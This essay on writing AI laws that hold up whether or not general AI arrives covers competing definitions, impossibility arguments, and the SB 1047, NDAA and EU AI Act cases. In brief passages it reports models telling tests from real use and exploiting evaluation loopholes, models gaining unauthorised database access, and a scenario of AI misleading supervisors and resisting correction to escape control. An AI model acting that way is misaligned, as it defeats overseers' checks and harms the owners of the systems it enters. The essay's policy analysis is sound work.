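# Writing AI rules that hold up whether or not general AI is possible

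## What does it mean for an AI rule to hold up?

AI regulation covers the laws, technical standards and official guidance that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns systems already in everyday use, such as software that screens job applicants, but a growing share concerns the most capable systems that developers can build. Experts disagree over whether AI with the general abilities of a human is impossible, far off, close, or already here. Legislators who vote on a bill now may not learn for years which experts were right, and in the meantime companies, courts and inspectors have to work with the law as written.

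A rule holds up if it stays sensible whichever experts prove correct. It need not be the best possible rule for any one future.

### General AI, superintelligence and transformative AI

General AI, which most of the literature calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers differ on which humans, which tasks and how close a match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and reserves the name AGI for a system that scores 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, instead defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The two standards can give different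 answers about the same system. In the 2025 test, OpenAI's GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A successor with the same gap might take over a great deal of paid work but could not score above 90% on the ten-ability scale.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used six positions from the literature to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance and failed under three others. An economic definition could not settle it without evidence of machines replacing workers, and the last position rejects a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the tally deserves little weight. But a court would still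 have difficulty applying a statute that took effect "when AGI arrives" and left the term undefined.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. In the familiar story, it follows soon after general AI. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) traces that story to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls its continued influence on debate a scandal. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes the mechanism behind the story more seriously. It cites engineers at some leading AI companies who report that current systems write most of the code for the next ones, and it describes this as an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The definitions of general AI and superintelligence do not require taking a side, because general AI could arrive and stay near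 the human level for a long time.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The idea comes from a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses alongside several alternatives. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) points out that the term makes no broad assumptions about the system itself. Many narrow programs could together amount to transformative AI even if none of them were general. A general AI would not qualify if it were never used outside the organization that developed it. The definition is hard to apply because nobody has fixed what would count as another industrial revolution. Some forecasters use a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, but officials could confirm that only after the change had begun.

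As of December 2026, AI fits none of these definitions neatly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) records that models have also found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert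 reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. People can therefore find evidence here either that general AI has arrived or that it is far away.

### Three cases

For a legislator, these views reduce to three cases: general AI may never arrive, may arrive decades from now, or may arrive within a few years. The last case includes the view that it is already here, because either way a bill that passes next spring has to work more or less as written. Sarma and colleagues note that some heads of leading AI companies expect general AI within one to four years, while the median answer in a large 2023 survey of researchers was 2047 for a stricter standard. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate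 dramatically.

AI could still change a great deal even if general AI is never built. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence, but the "normal" technologies they compare it with include electricity and the internet. Sarma and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities may also come before general AI, however it is defined. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is a problem even if it can't do other work, such as managing a restaurant.

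Deep uncertainty prevents lawmakers from putting odds on the three cases and legislating for the average. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes, and AI policy involves all three disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. On causes, Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, whereas many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. On values, a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

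### Two ways to fail

A rule can burden people over something that never happens. It can also prove useless when the thing does happen.

The burdens of too much preparation are mostly hard to see. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that big firms absorb more easily than startups, barriers to open-source development, limits on defensive uses of today's tools, and a chilling effect on research. Nobody can count the projects that were never started. The harms of an unprepared government would be vivid and traceable to a cause, such as a dangerous system sold without safeguards or a safety failure in a hospital. This difference in visibility tilts the debate toward early action. Advocates of early action often argue that too much preparation does little harm, while too little could do enormous harm. That argument has some merit, but Sarma and colleagues add that it can justify almost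 any precautionary spending, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

A rule can be useless even when its drafters were right to worry. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping. Winter and Bullock recount that the personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. People kept copying music, but Congress had guessed wrong about which machine they would use. An AI law could become useless in the same way if its drafters correctly foresaw a danger but described the wrong kind of system. It might well fail in both ways, requiring filings from companies that pose no risk and none from the company that does.

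### The parts of a rule

"The law failed" is too coarse a verdict to be of much use to a drafter. A rule has five parts, and each can break while the others work. Take an invented but fairly typical example:

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Who or what the rule covers | Developers that spend over $100 million on training a model |
| Trigger | When the duties begin | Just before the public release of the model |
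| Duty | What the covered party must do | Test whether the model helps people to make biological weapons, and report the results |
| Enforcement | Who checks, and what follows a breach | A state office reads the reports and can impose fines |
| Revision | How the text changes | The legislature passes a new bill |

A rule that covers only models above a certain training cost fails if a dangerous model turns out to be cheap. California nearly adopted such a rule in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, as Winter and Bullock recount. That figure leaves out the rest of the development, so it understates the total cost, but the omitted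 costs alone would hardly explain a sixteenfold gap.

A rule with the right scope can still fail if it is triggered by a model's release, because a developer may use the model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists.

Even if a rule has a better trigger, the duty it imposes may be weak. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore run the required test in good faith and wrongly report that the model is safe.

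An enforcement office without specialists cannot judge the reports it receives, and it may depend on company insiders for anything the reports leave out. California's current law on the most capable models, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but Winter and Bullock note that the protection covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer on another team who notices a danger that breaks no law does not have this protection.

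How long these faults last depends on how easily the rule can be revised. Changing the cost figure in SB 1047 would have required a new bill, which Winter and Bullock think would have taken many months to pass, if it passed at all. The EU's AI Act gives regulators wide powers to update its annexes and procedures, but they cannot use those powers to change its basic decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. That decision often leaves it unclear whether a developer who modifies an existing model has made a new one and so taken on the full set of duties.

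### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

Technology often changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, and Winter and Bullock think it is unusually severe for AI, partly because developers may not know at first what their own systems can do. Even specialists struggle to keep up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that by the end of the year the best models would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours on this measure, against five for its predecessor, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called the seven-week-old forecast much too conservative. The new measurement was itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a legislature that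 rewrote a statute in March to match it could easily have aimed too high or too low.

Writing the law is only part of the delay. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so an agency can be unprepared even when the law passes on time.

How quickly a rule must adapt depends on what it addresses. Productivity gains from electricity lagged its adoption in American factories by two to four decades, and if Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, many of AI's effects will also come slowly enough to watch. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues make a sensible distinction between security rules and labour policy. Security rules have to respond to what a model can do, possibly before anyone outside the developer has used it. Governments can wait for observed job losses before changing labour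 policy, provided that they have already built retraining programmes and unemployment insurance.

Even a legislature able to pass a law overnight would still have to know what to put in it. This leads to the evidence dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a choice between two risks. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. If bad rules were easy to repeal, acting early would carry little risk, but Winter and Bullock find that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect.

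One partial solution is a law that produces evidence, which is how Ziosi and colleagues read SB 53. On their reading, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies verify what they can, and later legislators know more than the present ones. Disclosure does not by itself stop a harm that occurs while the evidence is still coming in, and the approach is still subject to the problem that models can recognise tests. But a legislature that requires no disclosure may face the same dilemma in five years with little more evidence.

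### The opposite-view test

One test of an AI rule is whether someone with the opposite view of AI's future could tolerate it without having to agree with it. This shows what happens if the view behind the rule is wrong. A person sure that general AI will never arrive should be able to conclude that a rule written by someone who expects it in two years imposes little burden or does some good anyway. The person who expects it in two years should be able to conclude that the sceptic's rule would be useful once general AI arrived, or at least would not get in the way.

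Winter and Bullock's own programme holds up only in part. All of it starts from the assumption that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, but a sceptic could still accept one measure they favour, a reporting duty like the one that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped. By their account, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months, which is a small burden even if transformative AI never arrives. A sceptic could not so easily accept their call for governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. Winter and Bullock themselves concede that most of the programme would be redundant if progress levelled off.

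The sceptic's rules need the same test. Suppose a legislature, confident that general AI is impossible, leaves everything to existing product law and collects no information about new models. Someone who expects general AI within two years would find this intolerable, because the government would have neither the knowledge nor the staff to respond. If the legislature kept relying on product law but added a duty to report serious incidents, that person would object much less. The sceptic would benefit too, because incidents also happen with ordinary software.

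No AI rule will be acceptable to everyone. People who want AI development banned until its makers prove it safe will reject any rule that lets it continue, while those who think every AI-specific duty is harmful will reject any rule that imposes one. Better drafting can't resolve this disagreement, because much of it is about values. The test works better with an imagined critic who disagrees about what AI will become but weighs benefits and drawbacks in a fairly ordinary way.

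Failing the test doesn't prove a rule wrong either. If general AI is two years away, an expensive licensing scheme that sceptics detest might be worth the money. But the legislators who pass it are betting that general AI is near, and they owe the public a plan for what happens to the scheme if they are wrong.

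## Why do experts disagree about general AI?

Some of the disagreement about general AI is only apparent, because forecasters who use different definitions can name different dates without contradicting each other. The rest, according to Sarma and colleagues, comes from disputes over whether current methods can lead to general AI at all, how fast AI would improve as it got close, and how fast society would change in response. Some who think general AI is out of reach say they can prove it.

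### The intractability proof

The most formal skeptical argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But they claim that nobody could find the right program through machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

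They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer enjoys. Dr. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is available, including those that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists. The standard for success is also very low. The program only has to pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would:

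$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here *A*(*s*) is the program's response to a situation *s* from the pool of examples *D*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* contains the ones that a human might show in that situation. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*, the length of a situation's description. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show five of them, guessing works 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia needs a program that does a little better than that.

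The proof that this task is intractable runs through an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. The puzzle supplies examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit label, and a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. On the standard assumptions of the field, no method can solve large versions of it in a reasonable time.
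3. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the puzzle's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. Test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats a coin, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does. The learning method has solved the puzzle quickly.
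5. That contradicts step 2, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to learn human-like behaviour become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. They call the systems that companies build in the meantime "decoys", which seem human in casual tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because each also has to work in an unlimited range of situations.

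The problem is in step 3, where the proof applies a method for learning human behaviour to the puzzle's examples. The method has to work only on human behaviour, and these examples may look like nothing a person has ever done. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the contradiction follows only if the method works on every pool of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. No method can do that, because some functions are too hard to learn from examples, as computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The proof does not show that human behaviour is one of these functions.

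Guerzhoy also shows that the argument leads to false conclusions. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. The argument would then imply that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but programs have labelled them well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

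A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in leaning that makes a learning method good at some problems and poor at others. Some networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images, and a design that suits human behaviour might exist too. Another option is to look for a kind of human behaviour that is unlearnable. Encrypting messages with a secret random key would qualify, but nobody thinks general AI depends on predicting the encrypted text.

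This objection seems to refute the theorem as a claim about people. It does not show that general AI is possible, and Guerzhoy does not say it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that "possible in principle" is a much weaker claim than "inevitable".

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base a different case for impossibility on the world in which a mind has to work. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems only in part. They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on its context and history, and which has no stable set of possible states. They count the human organism and its surroundings as complex systems, and conclude that no machine will ever reach general AI.

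The technical part of the argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so a large crowd of players gains 5% per round on average. But a player who keeps going will typically see one win for every loss, which gives a multiplier of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. The average grows because a few very lucky players pull it up, while almost everyone else heads towards zero.

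In their view, real complex systems are much less regular than this gamble. Machine learning relies on the assumption that the world a model operates in resembles its training data. If the world keeps changing in ways that past data don't capture, good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

That is correct, but the model won't necessarily fail without a guarantee, and people don't have one either. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the human brain can react suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence means. But they are strict materialists, so they accept that at least one physical system can do this.

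Some critics therefore propose to simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of their environment, which nobody could obtain. This is a good argument against trying to copy a brain particle by particle, but most AI developers want to match what brains do, which might need far less detail.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) makes a version of this point against the pair's earlier book. On Rapaport's reading, the book shows at most that existing mathematics cannot fully model complex systems, then concludes that no mathematics ever could. That conclusion needs a proof like Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The book instead cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities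 for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come.

Rapaport also doubts that general AI needs perfect models. A self-driving car only has to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. Engineers built steam engines without being able to model them completely. People manage with partial and often mistaken models of the world, so it is unclear why a machine should need better ones.

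Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive when they criticize the other side's evidence. Leading models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software engineering. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and some leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. When a successor test that used private code was released in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, though this was partly because its tasks were harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a faulty test cannot show that an ability is missing. Faulty tests are still a reason for legislators to be wary of forecasts based on test scores.

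### Is general AI a coherent target?

Other critics think the whole debate is about a badly formed idea. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the shared label creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers use "general" for at least eight different properties, and a system could have one without the others. These properties include the number of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn new ones, and its performance on data unlike anything it has seen.

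Choosing between the definitions also involves values. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which gives no obvious weight to activities like caring for a relative at home. Generality also makes a product hard to test. An engineer can check a braking system under its normal operating conditions, which a system sold as suitable for everything doesn't have. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call postponing the decision about what a tool is for "generality debt", because somebody eventually has to make that decision.

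Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that even "artificial intelligence" names a coherent set of technologies. The term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. According to Bender, it was a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy and three co-authors needed a single label for the varied projects in a 1950s funding proposal.

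A disputed concept can still be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention privacy and fairness, whose meanings people have argued over for decades, yet legislatures have still passed privacy laws. More importantly, their argument is about what researchers should aim for, and it gives no reason to expect AI to stay weak. A company pursuing an incoherent goal can still build something powerful. Their criticism does count heavily against any forecast that gives a year for "AGI" without explaining what would have to happen by then.

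### Institutions and the pace of change

People can also believe that AI will become extremely capable and still expect its effects to arrive slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues do. They set out this view on a chart. One axis measures how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The other measures how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new ability and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational habits.

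Many heads of AI companies take AI's potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. More surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same. They focus on slowing the technology because they also expect it to overwhelm everything else. The opposite camp treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to fit AI around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

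In medicine, for example, an enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic answers that the main obstacle is clinical trials, which take years however good the drug is. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the obstacle, but also ask whether trials could safely become faster.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they are not arguing that AI is overrated. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they centre their policy on resilience to harm.

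Kapoor and colleagues' case for gradual change is most convincing for uses of AI that need other people's cooperation. A hospital has to buy the software, train its staff and satisfy a regulator. Criminals skip most of these steps. An AI company that uses its own models to do AI research also faces few outside bottlenecks, and if the models could take over most of that research, progress might speed up sharply before any other institution had time to react. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended research. If it starts to succeed, their case will become much harder to defend.

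### Short timelines and the surveys

Some of the people closest to the technology expect general AI very soon. In October 2026, *The Free Press Journal* reported in "It's Soon" that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it within two to three years. Hassabis defines general AI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". Judging by its name, Legg's milestone is easier to reach than Hassabis's.

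The case for short timelines relies on trends. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to forecasts are informative. The growth of computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investors are risking their own money, and models have improved fairly regularly with scale. Different forecasting methods have also moved in the same direction. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for general AI have gone from about 50 years away to about five, even under definitions that include robotics.

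These methods have serious weaknesses too. The field has almost no record of forecasts that have come due, so nobody knows how far to trust its forecasters. Popular tests often stop being informative within two years because models reach the top of the scale. Hassabis and Legg know more than most people about unreleased systems, but their company benefits if investors and governments believe that general AI is close. Sarma and colleagues sensibly want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

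Surveys of researchers reduce the problem of self-interest but bring others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, down from 2164. Sarma and colleagues count economic deployment as part of full automation, which would explain some of the gap between 2047 and 2116, but 69 years seems too long for deployment alone to explain.

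The wording of the question alone could shift an answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as everything the respondents had learned about AI in the previous year. The survey was still the most recent large one of experts when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. Its answers predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026, so a legislator should read 2047 as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

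### What the results of 2026 refute

In November 2026, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Earlier that year, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in algebra. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" that the example was very quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

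These results count against a prediction Landgrebe and Smith made in October 2026, that suitably designed tests would show models failing on text sequences absent from their training material. Nobody had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no training material contained one. Leaked answers, the usual explanation for suspiciously good scores, therefore cannot account for the proof.

A narrower form of Landgrebe and Smith's argument still holds. They are mainly concerned with settings where the rules shift and nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like, such as a long negotiation. Mathematics has explicit rules, and a proof is either valid or not, so success in mathematics is fairly weak evidence of how AI would perform in those settings. Kapoor and colleagues likewise see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

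The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is unaffected because it concerns programs that behave like people, and a program that proves what no person could prove does not behave like one. Their broader claim that engineers cannot feasibly build human-level reasoning or problem-solving is harder to defend, unless "human-level" means "in the way that humans do it, mistakes included". But a government worried about what a system can do has little reason to care whether it makes human mistakes.

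So the results refute claims that AI cannot do particular things, such as original mathematics. They leave open whether AI can match people across most cognitive tasks, and neither Hassabis nor Legg says it already does. Hassabis has proposed a more demanding test: training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Landgrebe and Smith disagree with him about the result but want a fairly similar experiment, with tests built on material that developers have kept out of training.

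### Which harms need general AI

Legislators can make progress without waiting for those experiments, because many of the harms that AI laws try to prevent do not depend on whether an AI system is general. It helps to ask what abilities a system would need to cause each harm.

| Harm | What the AI must be able to do | Does it need general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Find and exploit flaws in software | No |
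| Help with biological weapons | Give expert advice and solve laboratory problems | No |
| Fraud and impersonation | Produce convincing text, voices and video | No |
| Job losses in one occupation | Do that occupation's main tasks cheaply enough | No |
| Job losses in most occupations at once | Do most kinds of work | Yes, unless many narrow systems do it together |
| Runaway acceleration of AI research | Do most AI research | Not at first |
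| Permanent loss of human control | Plan, gain resources and resist correction in many areas | Probably |

Cyberattack is the clearest case of a dangerous ability that does not require general AI. Models have already exploited unknown software flaws, though they could not do everything a person can. AI has also improved fastest on tasks with checkable results, and a cyberattack has one because the intruder either gets in or does not.

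Someone convinced that general AI is impossible has almost as much reason to want rules on AI-enabled cyberattack as someone who expects general AI in 2028. The sceptics Landgrebe and Smith doubt that AI can be reliable in a changing world, and if they are right, a hospital should hesitate to let it treat patients unsupervised. But an attacker doesn't need reliable AI, because one success in a thousand targets can be enough. Institutional bottlenecks don't help much either, because an attacker needs nobody's approval, and the same bottlenecks may slow the defenders who have to install the repairs.

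Biological weapons are similar, except that the attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues suggest judging security measures by whether a new ability really changes the existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders or defeating safeguards that used to work. Officials can make that judgement without deciding whether the model is a general AI.

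The harms at the bottom of the table depend more on which experts are right. To escape human control for good, a system would probably have to obtain money and computers, mislead its supervisors, and anticipate their attempts to stop it. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but poor at everything else could not do all this. If general AI is impossible, rules aimed only at this danger will prevent little harm.

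AI research is a difficult case because a system that could do only this one job might help its developers build one that could do almost anything. If a law's duties began only when general AI arrived, they would come too late to cover the first system.

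## What do existing laws and standards assume about general AI?

Most AI laws never mention general AI, but many depend on an unstated assumption about it. For example, a legislature that requires people to supervise a machine assumes that they can. A rule's feasibility assumption is its unstated premise about which AI systems can or will exist. Drafters may not notice that they have made one, because it is often part of a definition or an exemption.

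### How to find the assumption

A reader can test what a clause assumes about general AI by working out what it would do if general AI never came and what it would do if general AI were already here. A clause that does its job in both cases makes no assumption worth worrying about. A clause that works in only one assumes that future, and its effect in the other matters a great deal, because it might just go unused or people might get hurt by relying on it. If general AI takes decades, the main question is whether the clause will still be in force by then.

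Section 1533 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 is a good clause to practise on because its assumption is easy to miss. It requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. If AI remains a collection of ordinary tools, the number of users is a reasonable guide to how much damage a bad tool could do. If general AI is already here, the department's most powerful system might have a dozen users, and the duty would not clearly cover it. Basumallik and colleagues worry about this kind of system. The drafters probably wanted only a manageable workload, but they still relied on AI remaining a collection of ordinary tools.

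The main US federal definition of AI, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That works well for a system that does a task somebody set. But a general AI might adopt goals that nobody gave it, and its developer could then argue that it was no longer legally "artificial intelligence". A court would probably reject the argument, since people chose the objectives used in training, but having to settle it after an accident would still be awkward. The EU's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, avoids the problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives". The US wording matches a 2019 definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, but the US statute still has it.

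A government can use the term "Super Intelligence" without assuming anything about general AI. In September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the old statutory definition, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The term therefore includes programs that recommend films. The order applies to correspondence, websites and other non-statutory documents, so it changes no duties, whether or not general AI is possible.

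The name "super intelligence" could still cause trouble if it spreads into contracts and guidance. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that works for both the state and federal governments will see two names for the same software. It may also see nearly the same word used with a very different meaning in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill to outlaw systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If that definition differs from the one in the statute, it could change which systems are covered as well as what they are called.

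### The Pentagon committee on AGI

One American law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), does treat general AI as a real possibility. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with members drawn from the most senior people in the Pentagon. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast the technologies that could lead to such systems, study what adversaries are doing, and examine how commanders could override AI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee ends on 31 December 2027.

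If general AI never arrives, part of the report won't be useful. The rest still will be, because the Pentagon and its adversaries will keep buying more capable AI. The committee also needs few resources. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, so it mainly takes up the time of some busy officials.

If general AI is already here, section 1535 addresses the right subject, but rather weakly. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. As of 30 June 2026, there was no public evidence that the committee existed, though the department had no duty to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing in March. Basumallik and colleagues think such attention from Congress could determine whether the committee does serious work or only meets a formal requirement. They also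 point out that the committee has no deliverable for the 11 months after its report. If general AI is decades away, those months hardly matter, but somebody will have to redo the forecasts long after the committee has gone.

Congress started from a bolder bill, *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. It would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" to write a strategy for the department to adopt AGI, including ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. A sceptic would see that as a plan to finance something that can't exist. The enacted version asks for a strategy on "advanced or general purpose" AI, drops the list of financing methods, and adds the work on human override. Someone who thinks general AI is impossible could accept that version, and someone who expects it next year would lose very little.

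Unlike the law, the bill defined AGI, as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". "Potential" is loose enough that an optimist could apply it to a model that has not yet matched anybody. In the law, section 1535 uses the term AGI four times without defining it, so readers have had to supply their own definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used one from IBM that requires AI to match people at *any* task, which is much harder than matching them at *most* tasks.

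This omission does little harm, because nothing in section 1535 takes effect when AGI arrives. The committee must report to Congress even if its members can't agree on a definition. The omission would matter much more in a law that required a licence to build AGI.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead assumes that people can oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too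 readily.

Critics sometimes overstate these duties. The article doesn't require anyone to understand every calculation inside the system, and it requires the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Even so, it depends on people having two different abilities. They must be able to stop the system, which takes a working button, and to recognise a bad output, so that they know when to stop it. For example, a weak chess player can switch off a chess program at any time but has little idea which of its moves to veto.

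The chess program also shows that the assumption can fail without general AI. It fails whenever a system becomes better at its task than the person who checks it, unless that person has another way to spot mistakes. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, questions whether people can supervise AI properly, since AI already shows signs of exceeding them in certain processes.

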